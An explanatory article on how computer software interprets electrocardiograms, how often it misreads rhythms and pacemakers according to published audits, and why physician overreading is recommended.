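# Computer-read electrocardiograms and the physicians who confirm them

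## How a computer reads an electrocardiogram and what an overread is

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard resting test takes about ten seconds, and physicians use it to look for heart attacks, abnormal rhythms and other heart disease. Most of the machines now on sale also interpret what they record. Within seconds, their software prints one or more diagnostic phrases, called machine statements, such as "normal sinus rhythm" or "atrial fibrillation". A physician then does an overread, which means reviewing the tracing together with the machine statements and either confirming or changing the report.

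Smulyan (2018), in *The Computerized ECG*, put the number of computer interpretations in the United States at more than 100 million a year. He credits the software with reading most normal ECGs accurately and shortening physicians' reading time. But he says it also makes errors, some of them critical, in reading abnormal rhythms, pacemakers and heart attacks, and he recommends an overread, in which a physician reviews the computer's interpretation. How well this works depends on how often the software errs and how often the reviewer notices. The way the software turns voltages into a diagnosis helps explain why some errors are more common than others.

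### What the tracing shows

A heartbeat begins as an electrical impulse. In a healthy heart, the impulse starts in the sinus node, spreads across the atria (the two upper chambers), pauses at a junction called the atrioventricular node, and then runs quickly through the ventricles (the lower chambers, which pump blood into the arteries). The electrocardiogram shows this activity as a series of waves. The small, rounded P wave comes from the atria. The tall, usually narrow QRS complex appears as the ventricles activate, and the broader T wave appears as they recover.

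The intervals between these marks matter as much as their shapes. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, and the QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. The RR interval is the time from one QRS complex to the next, so equal RR intervals mean a regular pulse.

A lead is a view of the heart's electrical activity from one direction. Ten electrodes yield twelve leads. The machine measures eight directly and calculates the other four. Lead III, for instance, is lead II minus lead I. The usual printout shows only 2.5 seconds of each lead, while the software has all ten seconds of all twelve.

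Four rhythms will come up again and again:

- In sinus rhythm, the normal one, a P wave precedes each QRS complex at a constant distance.
- In atrial fibrillation the atria have no organised activity. The baseline trembles or lies almost flat, P waves are absent, and the QRS complexes arrive at irregular intervals. The condition raises the risk of stroke, and physicians often treat it with anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting.
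- In atrial flutter the atria beat very fast but in good order, typically 200 to 350 times a minute, and the baseline often looks like the teeth of a saw. The ventricles may follow only every second wave, which gives a regular pulse near 150.
- In a paced rhythm an implanted pacemaker triggers some or all of the beats. Its pulse appears as a thin spike in front of the P wave, the QRS complex or both, if it appears at all: the pulses of modern devices are often too small to see on a standard tracing.

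Telling these apart depends heavily on the P wave, which is the hardest wave to find. In *Automated Electrocardiography and Arrhythmia Monitoring*, a review of the field's first quarter-century, Jenkins (1983) explained that a normal P wave is low and slow, so it resembles drift and noise, and that an abnormal one often coincides with a QRS complex or T wave, in which case even a person cannot separate them. *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, by a Japanese task force (Katoh, Yashima and colleagues, 2021), still named P-wave recognition as a primary factor in whether the automated diagnosis is correct.

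### From voltage to statement

A conventional algorithm measures the waves and then applies criteria that people wrote by hand or derived statistically. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) describes one such program in detail, and other makers' programs follow the same general plan. Neural networks, which learn from labelled tracings, came later.

The first step is to turn the signal into numbers. The 12SL program works on at least 500 voltage samples per second from each lead. Some of the company's machines also run a second channel, at 75,000 samples per second, only to detect pacemaker pulses.

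Filters then remove signals that cannot have come from the heart. One removes the hum of the mains supply, and another removes the slow drift caused by breathing and movement. A crude drift filter can distort the segment after the QRS complex so that it looks like a heart attack. The 12SL program avoids this distortion by running its filter forwards and then backwards over the ten-second recording. The operator can also choose a stronger filter to reduce muscle tremor on the printed page, but this setting does not affect the analysis, so the software may have analyzed a much noisier tracing than the printed one.

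Next the program finds the QRS complexes. GE Healthcare calls this step vital because a mistake here carries into every later step. The program removes any pacemaker spikes, keeps the middle frequencies in which QRS complexes stand out, and adds the result across all twelve leads. It counts a QRS complex when the sum crosses a threshold, then raises the threshold for 200 milliseconds so that it doesn't count the T wave as another beat. The program stores the shape of each new complex as a template and sorts later beats by whether they match it.

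From the sorted beats, the computer builds one representative beat per lead. It uses the type of beat that seems to originate highest in the heart's conduction system, even if another type is more common, provided there are at least three examples. It then lines up those beats and takes the median voltage at each instant. GE Healthcare illustrates the advantage of the median over the average with the voltages 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100. The median is 10, while the single outlier raises the average to 26.

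This cleans the signal very well, but it can remove P waves needed to diagnose the rhythm, because a P wave survives in the median beat only if it keeps a fixed distance from the QRS complex. The program therefore subtracts the QRS complex and T wave from the raw recording in two chosen leads and searches again for atrial waves. Each candidate gets a confidence score based on how closely it resembles the others. Where a P wave seems to be missing, the program repeats the search with a lower threshold.

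The program next measures where each wave begins and ends, how tall it is, and how long the intervals last. It then applies its criteria, starting with rhythm, because the rhythm determines which other tests make sense. For example, it does not look for signs of an old heart attack in a paced ventricular beat. It tests for artificial pacing, atrial flutter, rhythms from an unusual site in the atria, sinus rhythm and junctional rhythm (which starts near the atrioventricular node). It tests for atrial fibrillation only if it finds none of these. If it does not find that either, it assigns a vaguer label, the vaguest being "undetermined rhythm".

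The program produces text. Baxter's *Welch Allyn VERITAS with Adult and Pediatric Resting ECG Interpretation Physician's Guide* (2025) documents a rival program in which each statement can include a severity grade and a short reason, such as "QRS axis > 90", which the hospital can switch off. The most severe grade on the page becomes the overall conclusion at the bottom. All the statements are still unconfirmed at this point.

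### How "no P waves found" becomes "atrial fibrillation"

In an invented example, a 70-year-old man's tracing has twelve QRS complexes. The eleven gaps between them, in milliseconds, are 620, 940, 710, 1080, 560, 830, 990, 670, 1130, 750 and 850. They add up to 9,130, so the average gap is 830 milliseconds and the heart rate is about 72 beats a minute. Both searches for P waves find none.

Under GE Healthcare's 12SL rules, this rhythm is not paced, because there are no pacemaker spikes, and it is not flutter, because there is no run of atrial waves at 200 to 350 a minute. Sinus rhythm and rhythms from elsewhere in the atria require a P wave locked to the main type of beat, and the program has found none. Junctional rhythm does not require P waves, but the gaps between beats must be nearly equal, with a range below 10% of the average. Here the longest gap exceeds the shortest by 570 milliseconds,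 or 69% of the average. That leaves atrial fibrillation. One route to that statement requires an irregular rhythm, which the rules define as having a range above 15% of the average, among other conditions. The range here is well above that, and the machine prints "atrial fibrillation".

The Baxter program uses slightly different criteria for the same statement. It requires low or undetected P waves together with RR intervals that do not cluster. A steady sinus rhythm gives one cluster of intervals. Sinus rhythm with premature (early, extra) beats tends to give two, one of short intervals and one of normal length. In fibrillation, the intervals are scattered.

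The program in the example did not need positive evidence of fibrillation to report it. "No P waves found" can also mean that the program missed them. Suppose the same man is in sinus rhythm with many premature beats, and his P waves are too low for the program to detect. The program rules out sinus rhythm because it finds no P waves, the premature beats make the gaps uneven, and the printout may well be identical. Baxter's clustering test is meant to catch this case, though eleven intervals give it little data for finding clusters.

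The software can also miss atrial fibrillation. Katoh and colleagues describe a 71-year-old man whose tracing at a community check-up clearly showed it. The machine printed "first degree atrio-ventricular block with sinus arrhythmia", a diagnosis that requires P waves, and he was scheduled for re-examination in a year. The task force suspects that the software overlooked both the fibrillatory waves and the complete irregularity of the beats. It thinks the software may have mistaken large fibrillatory waves for P waves in other patients.

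### From the laboratory to the cart

The first programs only measured the waves. In 1957 Hubert Pipberger, a cardiologist at the Veterans Administration Hospital in Washington, began a project to have a computer find the beginning and end of each wave. According to Jenkins, Pipberger's group deliberately tested the program on 395 technically poor recordings, each of which took about 15 seconds of computing, and measurement failed only where the patient had an arrhythmia. Cesar Caceres started similar work in the same city in 1959. Pipberger used three leads at right angles to one another, which suited the mathematics, while Caceres used the twelve leads that physicians already knew and the criteria they already applied. Both men hoped to save the labour of measuring waves by hand.

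Diagnosis followed in the 1960s, mostly through decision trees. For example, if the QRS complex in a certain lead exceeded a certain height, the program printed "left ventricular hypertrophy" (a thickened main pumping chamber). One 1966 program, meant to show that a computer could help physicians who were not cardiologists, automated only the reasoning and left the measuring to technicians. It agreed with the cardiologist who overread its results on all but 19 of 4,469 tracings. In a one-year trial that began in Denver in 1969, a program descended from Caceres's work agreed completely with the reader on only 42% of tracings. Because the programs differed, these figures do not show which was better, but the wide gap suggests that the two studies counted agreement differently.

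Pipberger's 1975 program used Bayes' theorem to combine a tracing's measurements with the prior frequency of each disease, and it printed the most probable diagnosis. In a test that did not cover rhythm, it correctly classified 86% of 1,192 patients whose condition was known from other evidence, such as catheterisation, compared with 68% for a conventional reading of the twelve-lead ECG.

A large European project later compared programs of both kinds. Macfarlane and Kennedy (2021) recount in *Automated ECG Interpretation* that the programs with classical criteria came closer to the opinion of eight cardiologists, while the statistical programs came closer to the patients' documented diagnoses. A program's score therefore depends partly on the standard used to judge it. Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues (1989) pointed out in *Potential Benefits of a Computer ECG Interpretation System for Primary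 Care Physicians* that arrhythmias mostly lack any adequate check outside the ECG itself, which leaves expert readers as the standard for rhythm.

IBM led the commercial development of twelve-lead software, with programs by its researcher Ray Bonner. An early version printed a list of possibilities and the advice "A cardiologist should be consulted" when it could not tell certain fast rhythms apart. The 1972 version determined the rhythm separately from each of five groups of leads and printed "undetermined rhythm" if the results conflicted.

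Central processing brought the technique to places without a computer. Hospitals and doctors' offices sent tracings by telephone to a service bureau called Telemed, which returned a report within five minutes and offered a physician's overread as an option. The benefit to these users was having access to an interpretation at all. According to Jenkins, the number of computer-processed ECGs in the United States rose from 200,000 in 1970 to more than 7 million in 1978.

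Microprocessors then moved the software into the recording cart. The earliest such carts were about the size of a washing machine. Macfarlane and Kennedy recall an advertisement that promised an interpretation "within minutes", and object that no cardiologist would stand at a bedside that long for a second opinion. In 1982 the 12SL program went into a cart that could interpret an ECG in less than ten seconds. Tracings no longer had to be sent over a telephone line, and whoever was at the bedside had a printed diagnosis before any specialist had looked at them. Americans had roughly 100 million ECGs in 1983, and Grauer and colleagues cite an estimate that computers processed 15% of them. By 2018 the computer readings alone exceeded 100 million.

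### What the makers left to the physician

The makers of the documented programs do not claim that their software replaces the human reader. GE Healthcare describes the output as an initial interpretation that a physician may confirm, edit or delete, and warns that a qualified physician must review it. According to Baxter, software measures heights and durations more precisely than people do, but people are better at judging the overall pattern and can take the patient's history and symptoms into account.

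Because physicians review the readings, a manufacturer can also choose to accept certain errors. The Baxter program suppresses most statements about wave shape in paced beats but keeps its most severe warnings of a heart attack. The company acknowledges that this can produce a false "Acute MI" (myocardial infarction, or heart attack) and judges the risk acceptable because paced tracings make up a small share of the total in most hospitals. GE Healthcare cites a share of roughly 10% for ECGs recorded in hospital, which still leaves many tracings to check in a busy hospital.

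The makers and early users also expected the software to save physicians work. Grauer and colleagues thought its main benefit for primary care physicians was a backup opinion, and hoped it would eventually shorten reading times and provide a common vocabulary. GE Healthcare cites a 24% to 28% reduction in analysis time for experienced readers. Some of that time was surely spent on measuring and typing, which physicians can skip without harm. But if they also spend less time looking at the tracing, the overread becomes a weaker safeguard.

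### The path of one report

Suppose the 70-year-old man comes to an emergency department on a Saturday night with palpitations. A technician attaches the electrodes, enters his age and records a ten-second electrocardiogram. (If the technician enters no age, the Baxter program assumes 40 and prints a note about the assumption.) The cart prints the tracing with "atrial fibrillation" on it.

The emergency physician who asked for the test is the ordering physician. She can feel his pulse, ask about earlier episodes and repeat the recording. She also has to make a decision tonight, perhaps whether to start an anticoagulant, with the machine statement but without an overread.

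The cart also sends the recording to the hospital's ECG database for a cardiologist to overread. He may open it on Monday, among many others, often without having met the patient. He sees the tracing with the machine's statement already in place and can confirm, edit or delete that statement. His version becomes the official report. If he changes "atrial fibrillation" to "sinus rhythm with premature beats", the patient benefits only if someone who can act on the correction learns of it.

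Smulyan argues for the overread on the grounds that trained physicians have clinical context that the computer lacks. This applies well to the ordering physician but less well to the overreading cardiologist, who contributes expertise and may have little more information about the patient than the computer has.

Overreaders have not always been physicians. At the Mayo Clinic, which was reportedly recording over 100,000 ECGs a year in the early 1970s, experienced technicians learned to review the computer's initial reports and eventually did the overreads independently.

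A confirmed report also affects later ones. Many systems compare a new ECG with the patient's previous one and print what has changed. If the earlier interpretation is wrong, the error carries into the comparison. Jenkins described an early system that reported changes that had never happened, then reported further changes relative to those.

### Four ways to score a reading

Sensitivity is the share of tracings with a condition that the machine labels as having it. Specificity is the share of tracings without the condition that the machine leaves unlabelled. Positive predictive value is the share of the machine's positive labels that are correct, and it matters most to a physician holding a printout that reads "atrial fibrillation".

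Positive predictive value is lower when a condition is rarer, even with the same software. Macfarlane and Kennedy give an example with 10,000 people, of whom 500 have some abnormality, and a program with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The program correctly flags 400 of the 500 and wrongly flags 1,900 of the other 9,500. Of its 2,300 positive statements, 400 are right, so its positive predictive value is 17.4%. If half of the 10,000 had the abnormality, the same program would make 4,000 correct positive statements and 1,000 false ones, and its positive predictive value would be 80%.

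Overall accuracy, the share of tracings the machine gets right, is the easiest measure to report and often the least informative. Bonner's 1972 program identified the rhythm correctly in 93% of 1,435 test ECGs. But 91% of those ECGs showed normal sinus rhythm, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 91%.

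## How often the machine misreads rhythms and pacemakers

A figure like Bonner's 93% means little unless it is broken down by rhythm, which several groups have since done. In these audits, experts reread a batch of ECGs and count the machine statements they disagree with. Error rates vary between audits, but the pattern is mostly the same. The software seldom misses sinus rhythm, does much worse on other rhythms, and does badly on pacemakers.

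Poon, Okin and Kligfield (2005), in *Diagnostic performance of a computer-based ECG rhythm algorithm*, examined 4,297 consecutive recordings at a New York university hospital that used GE Healthcare's software. One of two experienced cardiologists overread each tracing, and the other reviewed every case in which the first had disagreed with the software's reading. The cardiologists revised 565 rhythm statements, or 13.1%. The 343 tracings with pacemaker activity, 8% of the sample, accounted for 258 of these revisions. In the other 3,954 tracings, the cardiologists revised 307 statements, or 7.8%.

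About half of those 307 revisions concerned the main rhythm, so the machine got the main rhythm wrong in 3.8% of tracings from people without pacemakers. The rest concerned ectopic beats, which start outside the sinus node, and mislabeling them usually matters less to the patient. The 3.8% error rate is low largely because nine in ten patients were in sinus rhythm, which the software missed only 1.3% of the time. When the rhythm was something else, the machine called it sinus in 9.9% of cases.

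For atrial fibrillation, the software missed 9.2% of cases and printed the diagnosis on 1.1% of the tracings that showed another rhythm. Roughly 249 of the 3,954 patients had fibrillation, and the software found about 226 of them. It also wrongly diagnosed fibrillation in about 41 of the other 3,705. By these figures, about 15% of its atrial fibrillation diagnoses were false.

Shah and Rubin (2007), in *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm*, had two expert overreaders check 2,112 randomly selected ECGs. The machine identified the rhythm correctly in 88.0% of them, including 95.0% of the tracings in sinus rhythm (1,666 of 1,753) and 53.5% of those in other rhythms (192 of 359). More than half of the 254 tracings with a wrong rhythm also had another major error. That fits how the programs work, since they use the rhythm to select which later tests to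 run.

### The newest audit and its 39%

Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) report a much higher error rate in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*. They used a Spacelabs machine to record ECGs from 526 adults with cardiovascular complaints. Specially trained medical students read the tracings, and two cardiologists then checked those readings without seeing the machine's interpretation. By their count, the machine misread 208 tracings, or 39.5%.

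The paper's numbers don't quite add up. The correct and incorrect readings total 527, one more than the number of patients, and the breakdown by type of error covers only 193 misread tracings, which would be 37%. A bigger problem is that the paper's error rate is hard to compare with Poon's 13%, which covers only rhythm. Kraik and colleagues counted mistakes of every kind, including those about chamber size, the heart's electrical axis and ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle).

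In the newer data, the machine reported a nonexistent rhythm disturbance in 41 patients and missed a real one in 33, so it misread the rhythm in at most 74 of 526 patients, or 14%. This is nearly the same as Poon's figure from twenty years earlier, which came from a different manufacturer's machine. The two groups of patients were too different for this to prove a lack of progress, but there is no sign of a large improvement.

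Guglin and Thatai (2006), whose audit Kraik and colleagues use for comparison, also counted errors of every kind but found far fewer. Their cardiologists disputed 206 of 2,072 machine readings, or 9.9%. Of these, 178 concerned rhythm, pacemakers or conduction (the passage of the impulse through the heart), and only 16 concerned ischaemia or heart attacks. The readers in the 2025 study faulted the machine on ischaemia 74 times in a sample a quarter of the size. Part of the gap between 10% and 39% therefore probably comes from how strictly the readers judged small changes after the QRS complex, and has little to do with rhythm.

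### Seven programs, one set of tracings

Each of these audits tested one program on one group of patients, so a high error rate could be due to either the software or the patients. De Bie, Martignani and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs in identifying arrhythmia* by testing seven makers' programs on the same tracings. Because the makers do not release their programs for such tests, the researchers turned stored recordings back into voltages and played them into seven physical electrocardiographs, three times each. For every tracing, they kept the most representative or the least alarming of the three interpretations.

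The final set contained 2,123 ECGs from hospitals, acute-care centres and an ambulance service in Europe, the United States and Australia, none of them from patients with pacemakers. The researchers checked 282 of the tracings on which all seven programs gave the same rhythm, found no errors, and accepted the programs' rhythm for all such tracings. A cardiologist read the other 346 without seeing the programs' statements, and De Bie, who worked for the maker of one of the programs, then confirmed the cardiologist's readings. That is a weakness, although the paper identifies the programs only by letter, so no maker can use its program's results in advertising.

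The programs missed between 7.5% and 12.0% of the non-sinus rhythms, and Poon's 9.9% falls in the middle of that range. Shah and Rubin's machine misread far more, labeling about a third of non-sinus rhythms as sinus. This gap could be partly because the two lower estimates exclude patients with pacemakers, and a random sample of hospital tracings would normally include some.

The false-positive rate for atrial fibrillation and flutter together ranged from 0.7% to 4.4%, depending on the program. Of the 2,123 tracings, 183 showed one of these rhythms and 1,940 did not, so the number of false alarms would have ranged from about 14 to about 85. Every program found at least 90% of the true cases, or 165. About one in three "fibrillation or flutter" statements was therefore wrong with the program that had the highest false-positive rate, compared with fewer than one in ten with the program that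 had the lowest, so a hospital's choice of machine affects how much its overreaders have to correct.

Each of the seven missed between 30.5% and 55.9% of the remaining abnormal rhythms. There were only 59 such tracings, so these percentages are imprecise.

### What the makers trade away

Programs differ partly by design, because a maker that tunes its software to catch more cases of a rare rhythm will also report that rhythm more often by mistake. GE faced this trade-off when users told the company that its 12SL program reported certain rare rhythms too readily. In *Enhanced Rhythm Analysis for Resting ECG Using Spectral and Time-domain Techniques* (2003), GE engineers Farrell, Xue and Young compared an older version of the program with a new one on 69,957 ECGs from four hospitals, taking the physician-confirmed report as correct. They excluded tracings with a confirmed paced rhythm, except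 for demand pacing, in which the pacemaker paces the heart only when needed.

| Confirmed rhythm | ECGs | Sensitivity, old → new | Positive predictive value, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinus rhythm | 62,397 | 95.7% → 98.2% | 98.5% → 98.3% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 5,163 | 79.7% → 89.0% | 86.1% → 91.9% |
| Rhythm from an unusual site in the atria | 1,066 | 56.9% → 35.2% | 34.9% → 63.4% |
| Junctional and other rhythms without visible P waves | 635 | 46.3% → 63.1% | 20.9% → 38.1% |
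| Atrial flutter | 576 | 51.2% → 55.0% | 42.4% → 50.7% |
| Second- or third-degree atrioventricular block | 120 | 56.8% → 49.1% | 9.5% → 18.1% |

Overall disagreement with the confirmed reports fell from 6.9% to 4.1%. Most of that gain came from sinus rhythm because it was so common. An extra 2.5% of 62,397 tracings is about 1,560 ECGs. The new version missed more atrioventricular blocks, in which impulses from the atria fail to reach the ventricles, than the old one did. The engineers accepted this in exchange for fewer false reports, but more than four out of five of the new version's block statements still disagreed with the physician, as did half of its flutter statements.

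These figures are from 2003, and the 12SL program had reached version 22 by the time De Bie and colleagues tested it. The pattern in the right-hand column will probably persist in later versions, though, because most of these rhythms are rare.

### Why the program loses the rhythm

Misreadings usually start with the P wave, sometimes because the program looks for it in the wrong leads. The older GE version searched two preferred leads and switched to a neighbouring lead only if one of them was noisy. Farrell and colleagues found that it was printing "junctional rhythm" for patients whose P waves were clearly visible in other leads. The new version scores the leads and picks the best limb lead and the best chest lead for each patient.

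A program can also detect atrial waves that aren't there when it subtracts the T waves to uncover P waves. A patient's T waves vary slightly in height and length. If the typical T wave that the program subtracts doesn't line up with the real one, a small bump remains, which the program can misread as atrial activity. The engineers reduced the problem by aligning the waves on the T wave itself instead of on the QRS complex, as the older version had done.

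The software misreads atrial flutter when the ventricles follow every second flutter wave and the pulse is regular. One wave of each pair may be buried in the QRS complex or the T wave. The other then sits at a fixed distance before the next QRS complex, where a P wave would be, so everything the program can measure matches a fast sinus rhythm.

Farrell and colleagues tackled this problem with frequency analysis. The program removes the QRS complexes and calculates how much of the remaining signal repeats at each rate. In one of their examples, a sharp peak appears at 334 a minute, far too fast for sinus rhythm in an adult. But many flutter tracings lack a clear peak and others have several, so the program kept its older criteria as well. Because the problem is hard, sensitivity for flutter rose only modestly in the table, from 51.2% to 55.0%.

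Machines can miss atrial fibrillation when its waves are large or very small. Kraik and colleagues reproduce the ECG of a 70-year-old woman with coarse (large-waved) fibrillation, which their machine read as sinus rhythm with two kinds of atrioventricular block and premature beats. If the waves are very small and the beats are fairly evenly spaced, the tracing can look normal. Katoh and colleagues saw several patients whose fibrillation had gone untreated for many years because the machine kept printing "normal sinus rhythm".

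False diagnoses of atrial fibrillation mostly occur when the program finds no P waves and premature beats make the rhythm uneven, as in the invented example of the 70-year-old man. Neither an uneven rhythm nor a missing P wave is necessary for the program to misread a rhythm. In a 57-year-old man in the 2025 audit, the program correctly identified the premature beats but mistook the normal pause after them for a dropped beat and diagnosed a second-degree block.

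The opposite mistake was more dangerous. Katoh and colleagues describe a 50-year-old woman who went to her family physician with dizziness and a heart rate of 35. She had complete block, in which the atria and ventricles beat independently, but the machine printed "first degree atrio-ventricular (AV) block with bradycardia". First-degree block is only a delay and is often harmless. She later received a permanent pacemaker. To recognise complete block, a program must find P waves that can fall anywhere in the cycle, including on top of other waves, and establish that they have no fixed relation to the QRS complexes. At 35 beats a minute, a ten-second recording contains only about six QRS complexes.

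Tremor, movement and loose electrodes add waves that don't come from the heart. Kraik and colleagues also saw machines count T waves as QRS complexes, which doubles the reported heart rate. Fast rhythms are harder to read because the gap between one T wave and the next QRS complex shrinks until the P wave is no longer visible. In the comparison of seven programs, the average false-positive rate for fibrillation and flutter rose from 1.6% below 100 beats a minute to 3.5% at or above it, and the share of missed cases rose from 5.3% to 7.3%.

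### Pacemakers

Poon found that three-quarters of the computer's statements on paced tracings needed revision, but gross failure, in which the machine missed the pacemaker entirely, occurred in only 35 of the 343 tracings, or 10%. In 138 tracings it recognised some pacing but failed to report an evident underlying rhythm, such as sinus rhythm or fibrillation. It correctly identified pacing of both atria and ventricles in only 73 of 260 cases. In the rest, it most often reported ventricular pacing alone, a fairly minor error.

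Leaving out the underlying rhythm matters when it is atrial fibrillation, because the atria still fibrillate and the risk of stroke remains. A pacemaker that drives every ventricular beat makes the pulse regular, which removes the irregularity that programs and people rely on to spot fibrillation. A printout reading "ventricular paced rhythm" is then correct but incomplete, and a reader who confirms it may never look at the atria.

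In a statement from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital (2005), Kligfield said the software misread pacemakers mainly because it failed to recognise the small, brief pulses of modern devices. Sometimes it detected the pulse but still misjudged the overall rhythm.

The brevity of a pacing pulse matters as much as its size. The pulse typically lasts about half a millisecond, while an ordinary ECG channel that takes 500 samples a second records a value every two milliseconds, so a pulse can begin and end between two samples. According to *Car Seats with Capacitive ECG Electrodes Can Detect Cardiac Pacemaker Spikes* (2020), a filter that removes high frequencies also widens the spike, one that removes low frequencies adds a tail behind it, and the result can resemble a QRS complex. Sampling many thousands of times a second preserves the spike but lets in more electrical noise from the muscles.

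When the program misses the pacemaker's spike, it attributes the beat to something else. A beat that starts at a pacing wire in the right ventricle spreads slowly and produces a broad QRS complex, much like that of left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's own wiring. The machine in the 2025 audit diagnosed this block in a 69-year-old man whose heart was being paced. It mistook paced beats for premature ventricular beats in two other patients, and atrial pacing for flutter in a fourth. A program that hasn't detected pacing may also go on to test for an old heart attack.

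Herman, Demolder and colleagues give a second estimate for GE's program in *Validation of an automated artificial intelligence system for 12-lead ECG interpretation* (2023). They tested a 2005 version on ECGs from a Belgian heart centre, and it recognised 70.2% of 242 paced rhythms, compared with 88.0% of 100 cases of fibrillation and 83.3% of 54 cases of flutter. Several of the researchers worked for a company that sells a competing product. They also deliberately included a high proportion of abnormal tracings, so the overall error rate would not apply to an ordinary hospital. The sensitivities for each rhythm are more informative, and they broadly agree with Poon's audit.

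When the program in that test reported a paced rhythm, it was right 99.4% of the time. Almost all its errors were paced rhythms it failed to report. These are harder for a physician to catch than a wrong statement, because there is nothing printed to check against the tracing, and the pacemaker spike may be invisible on paper too.

Both GE estimates concern software from around 2005. Kligfield said then that the manufacturer was redesigning its hardware and software for detecting pacemakers, so Poon's 75% should not be applied to current machines. Kraik and colleagues found five pacing errors in 2025 on another manufacturer's device, including one in a tracing with visible pacing spikes. An error rate can't be calculated without a count of the paced patients, but the five errors show that the problem persists.

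### The same machine at a check-up

In Shah and Rubin's study, the machine correctly labelled 1,666 of the 1,753 tracings in sinus rhythm. Its specificity for sinus rhythm was 66.3%, so it also gave a sinus label to 33.7% of the 359 non-sinus tracings, or about 121. Of its roughly 1,787 sinus labels, 6.8% were therefore wrong. This share was low because non-sinus rhythms were much rarer than sinus rhythm. The machine reported something other than sinus rhythm on the remaining 325 tracings. In 238 of these, nearly three in four, the patient did have another rhythm, though not always the one printed. The other 87 were false alarms.

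Now suppose the same machine reads the ECGs of 1,000 people at a routine check-up, of whom only 20 have a rhythm other than sinus. It flags 66.3% of the 20, or about 13. It also wrongly flags 5.0% of the 980 people in sinus rhythm, or about 49. (Shah and Rubin separately give a sensitivity of 72% for non-sinus rhythms, which these counts do not reproduce. Using it would add one true alarm.)

| | Another rhythm | Sinus rhythm | Total |
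|---|---|---|---|
| Machine reports another rhythm | 13 | 49 | 62 |
| Machine reports sinus rhythm | 7 | 931 | 938 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 13 of the 62 alarms, about one in five, are true. The sinus statements have become more trustworthy, with 7 of 938 wrong. But to find those seven, a physician must examine all 938 tracings with the same care, and will find nothing wrong with the rhythm in more than 99% of them.

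Even without Shah and Rubin's rather high error rates, the check-up would produce many false alarms. De Bie and colleagues tested seven programs, whose false-positive rates ranged from 2.1% to 5.5%. At the lowest rate, the check-up would produce about 21 false alarms and roughly 18 true ones. At the highest, it would produce 54 false alarms. Real check-ups might produce somewhat fewer, because younger and healthier people have fewer of the premature beats that the software can misread. In the 2025 audit the machine misread 32% of the tracings from patients under 60 and 46% of those from older patients.

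Katoh and colleagues reviewed 50,000 consecutive overread ECGs from medical check-ups in Japan, recorded on Japanese machines, and found an inappropriate machine diagnosis in 1,108 (2.2%). Only 54 of these involved atrial fibrillation, and most of the 54 were false alarms in people with frequent premature beats or sinus arrhythmia, a usually harmless variation in the normal rhythm. The group also reviewed 272 consecutive errors from a cardiology clinic, and in 51 of them the machine had missed atrial fibrillation.

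Few people at a check-up have fibrillation, so the machine has few cases to miss and many chances to raise a false alarm. In a cardiology clinic, there are more cases to miss and fewer chances for false alarms. The 2.2% figure therefore does not show that the Japanese programs are six times as accurate as the one in New York, where patients were sicker and many had pacemakers.

### Who decides that the machine was wrong

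Rhythm audits judge the software against an expert's reading of the same ten-second tracing. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms*, a review of research up to 2002, found that physicians of all specialties and levels of training often erred when measured against expert electrocardiographers, as did the software. The review treats a panel of experts as the usual gold standard, but experts also disagree with one another. De Bie and colleagues asked three experienced cardiologists which tracings needed prompt attention for a possible heart attack, and one flagged about twice as many as another. The two who differed most worked in the same department. Temperament probably affects rhythm readings less, but an audit that relies on a single reader will still count some of that reader's mistakes as machine errors.

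Researchers often exclude tracings on which experts disagree. Herman and colleagues dropped every tracing that their two cardiologists read differently, and they acknowledge that this may have removed the more complex cases. A program tested on the remaining tracings will look better than it would in a hospital, where someone has to interpret the difficult ones too.

A further problem is anchoring, in which a reference reader who has seen the machine's statement may be swayed towards it. Kraik and colleagues and De Bie and colleagues guarded against this by hiding the machine's output from their readers. In the 2005 audit, however, Poon and colleagues sent the second reader only the cases where the first cardiologist disagreed with the machine, so any wrong statement the first cardiologist accepted was counted as correct.

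Farrell and colleagues, the GE engineers, acknowledge the same weakness in their much larger sample. They write that a physician "may not wish to spend time correcting" statements that seem marginal, and that the original machine reading may influence the overreader. Their 4.1% is therefore a rate of disagreement with reports that physicians had confirmed after seeing output from an earlier version of the same program. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) drew on 159,630 ECGs from routine practice at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. Those records also show only what physicians changed, and physicians may have left some errors uncorrected.

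The size of the distortion depends on how attentive the readers are, which is itself in doubt. If a machine misreads 100 of 1,000 tracings and the overreader corrects 70 of them, an audit that uses the confirmed reports as the reference standard will count 70 errors and put the machine's accuracy at 93%, when it was really 90%. The audit will also make it appear that the physician corrected every error, because the 30 that were missed are counted as correct readings.

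## Who must confirm a machine reading, and whether "normal" ones can skip review

If a physician misses an error in the computer's reading, the error goes into the record with the physician's name on it. The duty to confirm readings comes from professional recommendations and manufacturers' warnings, and in the United States payment rules add a financial reason to do it.

The main document is *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), a joint statement of the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and the Heart Rhythm Society. It calls computer interpretation an adjunct to the human reader and states that "all computer-based reports require physician overreading". That sentence makes no exception for normal ECGs, sets no deadline and does not specify what kind of physician should do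 the reading.

Kligfield and colleagues drew their evidence mostly from comparisons of programs with experts. In the large European project, which tested 15 programs on patients with documented heart disease, the median program classified 91.3% of ECGs correctly and the median cardiologist 96.0%. The test covered heart attacks and thickened heart muscle, where exact measurement matters a lot and should give a computer an advantage. They also relied on the review of reading competence up to 2002, which found that programs did worse than expert readers but helped less expert ones. This evidence supports review by an expert, but any physician can satisfy the rule.

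In *Computer-Interpreted Electrocardiograms*, Schläpfer and Wellens (2017) argued that an experienced ECG reader should confirm each report, because an inexperienced physician who ordered the ECG may accept a wrong machine statement and then order useless tests or dangerous treatment. They called systematic overreading "mandatory" and tied it to continuing training. GE HealthCare, a manufacturer, quotes this passage on its website in *The Role of an ECG Interpretation Algorithm*. The paper is a review article, so hospitals are not required to follow it.

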